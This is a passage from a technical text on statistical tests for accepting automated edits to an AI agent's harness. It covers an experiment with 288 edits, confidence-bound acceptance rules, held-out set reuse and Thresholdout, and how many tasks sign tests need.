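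### An experiment with 288 edits

Cai and colleagues tried a related test on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. GPT-5.4 mini produced 288 harness edits, writing some independently and revising others after seeing earlier results. The target was a contribution of at least 0.05 from failures and an average change of at most 0.50 on successes.

The researchers measured each edit on 56 tasks, with three new runs of each version per task. By these estimates, 95 of the 288 edits met the target. The acceptance test used 48 other tasks and required confidence limits, rather than estimates, to meet the target. It accepted two edits, both of which also met the target on the 56 tasks.

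One rejected edit had raised the number of successful runs on the separate tasks from 56 to 89 out of 168. In the acceptance test its estimated contribution was 0.146, but the lower confidence limit was 0.038, just short of 0.05. The 48 tasks were too few to confirm a large improvement. Some of the other 94 edits may have met the target by luck, since each task was run only three times.

The experiment is weak evidence about Two-Gate. Its acceptance test used different confidence intervals from Two-Gate's and counted only losses on successes. The target was too lax to ensure improvement. By the paper's condition, a contribution of 0.05 outweighs a change of 0.50 on successes only if the agent fails more than 90% of its tasks. The test accepted only two edits, which is too few to show how often such a test accepts a bad one.

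### New tasks for every round

Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, derive a simpler test that measures the overall difference directly. In each of T rounds, the system settles on up to K candidates and then draws m new tasks. It accepts a candidate only if the candidate's average score on those tasks exceeds the current agent's by more than

√(2 ln(KT/α) / m),

where α is the total risk of accepting any harmful edit in the whole series. The table shows how many tasks each round needs at α = 0.05.

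| Comparisons in the whole series, K × T | Tasks per round to accept a measured gain of 0.10 | Tasks per round to accept a measured gain of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 600 | About 2,400 |
| 100 | About 1,520 | About 6,080 |
| 10,000 | About 2,440 | About 9,760 |

Correcting for many candidates requires fairly few extra tasks because the number of tasks needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. A hundred times as many comparisons requires at most about two and a half times as many tasks. Drawing new tasks every round increases the total more. With five candidates in each of 20 rounds and gains of 0.05, the system would use about 122,000 tasks.

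Wei and colleagues' test needs only one run of each version per task, because it averages signed differences over many tasks, which cancels random gains and losses. They do not cancel in Two-Gate's measure of change on successes, which counts both as change. But Two-Gate limits how much an edit may disturb tasks that already work, whereas Wei and colleagues' test accepts any amount of disruption if the average improves.

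Their test tasks come in equal shares from every round so far, so a gain on this mixture can hide a loss on one round's tasks. A separate bound covers such losses. If each later update may lower the score on an old set of tasks by at most some allowance, the total loss is at most the sum of the allowances. Twenty updates that may each lose 0.01 can therefore lose 0.20. The bound assumes that every update stays within its allowance, and checking this requires enough data on each old set. Comparing each score with its previous best, as ReForge does, limits how much these losses accumulate.

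Errors in scoring also raise the required gain. If an automatic judge's average score for a harness can be off by up to 0.02, an edit must gain a further 0.04, because the judge may score the new version 0.02 too high and the old one 0.02 too low.

### Why a held-out set wears out

Most systems, including Self-Harness, reuse one held-out set because new tasks are expensive. Wei and colleagues point out that their guarantee does not apply to Self-Harness, because its later edits depend on earlier results from the same set.

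Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how large the resulting error can be. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen by coin toss, and split them equally into a training set and a held-out set. No method can predict such labels with more than 50% accuracy.

A simulated analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label was large enough, and had the same sign, in both the training and held-out sets. The analyst then built a classifier that predicted each label by a vote among the 500 variables with the strongest training correlations. It scored over 63% on the held-out set. Each variable had been kept partly because of chance patterns in that set, and the vote combined hundreds of these small advantages. A rule-writing loop can overfit the held-out set in the same way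 if it keeps a series of small edits because each raised the held-out score.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which reveals as little as possible about the held-out set. For a harness, it would work as follows.

1. The optimiser can study the training tasks freely, but it can query the held-out tasks only through Thresholdout.
2. It submits an edited harness. Thresholdout calculates the average score on both sets.
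3. Thresholdout compares the difference between the averages with a threshold, after adding random noise to the threshold.
4. If the difference is smaller, Thresholdout returns the training score. The optimiser learns only that the two scores are close.
5. If the difference is larger, the edit has probably overfitted. Thresholdout returns the held-out score with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
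6. When the budget runs out, Thresholdout stops answering.

The noise hides the influence of any single held-out task, so the optimiser can't gradually adapt its edits to those tasks. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50%. When 20 of the variables did predict the label, the analyst still found a useful classifier.

The number of held-out cases needed grows logarithmically with the number of questions, but much faster with the number of times the optimiser overfits. The constants in the proof are also so large that 100 questions, with a budget of ten, an error of 0.05 and a 5% risk, require about 55 million held-out cases. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those constants for direct use. Their experiment worked with 10,000 cases and less noise, but without the formal guarantee.

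A simpler option is to release only a yes or no. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) takes this approach, and Dwork and colleagues analyse a version called SparseValidate. Suppose a loop tests one edit per round for 20 rounds. It makes only 20 comparisons, but each edit may depend on all the earlier answers, so there are up to 2²⁰ − 1, or about a million, edits it might have tested.

With a million comparisons in Wei and colleagues' formula, a gain of 0.05 requires about 13,500 tasks in one reused set, compared with about 96,000 in total for 20 new sets. If the loop stops after three acceptances, only 1,350 edits are possible, and about 8,200 tasks are enough. These reductions disappear if the loop also shows scores or records from the held-out tasks to the language model, because many more sequences of answers are then possible.

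### Whether a few dozen failures are enough

A log of a few dozen failures falls far short of these sample sizes. Suppose a system collects 36 new failures among 300 tasks, a failure rate of 12%, and its agent always behaves the same way, so repeated runs add no error. With the risk settings from a worked calculation by Cai and colleagues, the margin of error on the contribution from failures is about 0.20. Even a perfect repair contributes only 0.12, so Two-Gate can't accept any edit.

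The calculation, which is an illustration rather than a recommended design, uses 1,000 failures, 2,000 stored records and 20,000 runs of each version per task. Testing one edit this way would take more than 100 million agent runs. Even with that many runs, at δ = 0.05, Two-Gate could accept a perfect repair only if the agent failed at least 22% of its tasks.

Much of this data is needed only because the formulas allow for the worst case. A sign test needs less data if the only question is whether an edit helps at all. The system runs the old and new versions once each on a fixed number of new tasks and counts only the tasks where their results differ. If the edit doesn't help, each difference is at least as likely to be a loss as a gain, so six gains and no losses would have a probability of at most 1/64, or 1.6%. A perfect repair of an agent that fails 12% of the time would produce about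 six gains in 50 tasks.

Keeping the total risk at 5% across 100 comparisons, each on new tasks, requires 11 gains and no losses in each comparison. The same perfect repair would need about 92 tasks per comparison to meet that requirement. Weaker edits need more tasks. One that repairs a quarter of the failures and breaks nothing needs about 200 tasks to produce the six gains required for even a single comparison. An agent whose results vary from run to run needs still more, because chance adds both gains and losses.
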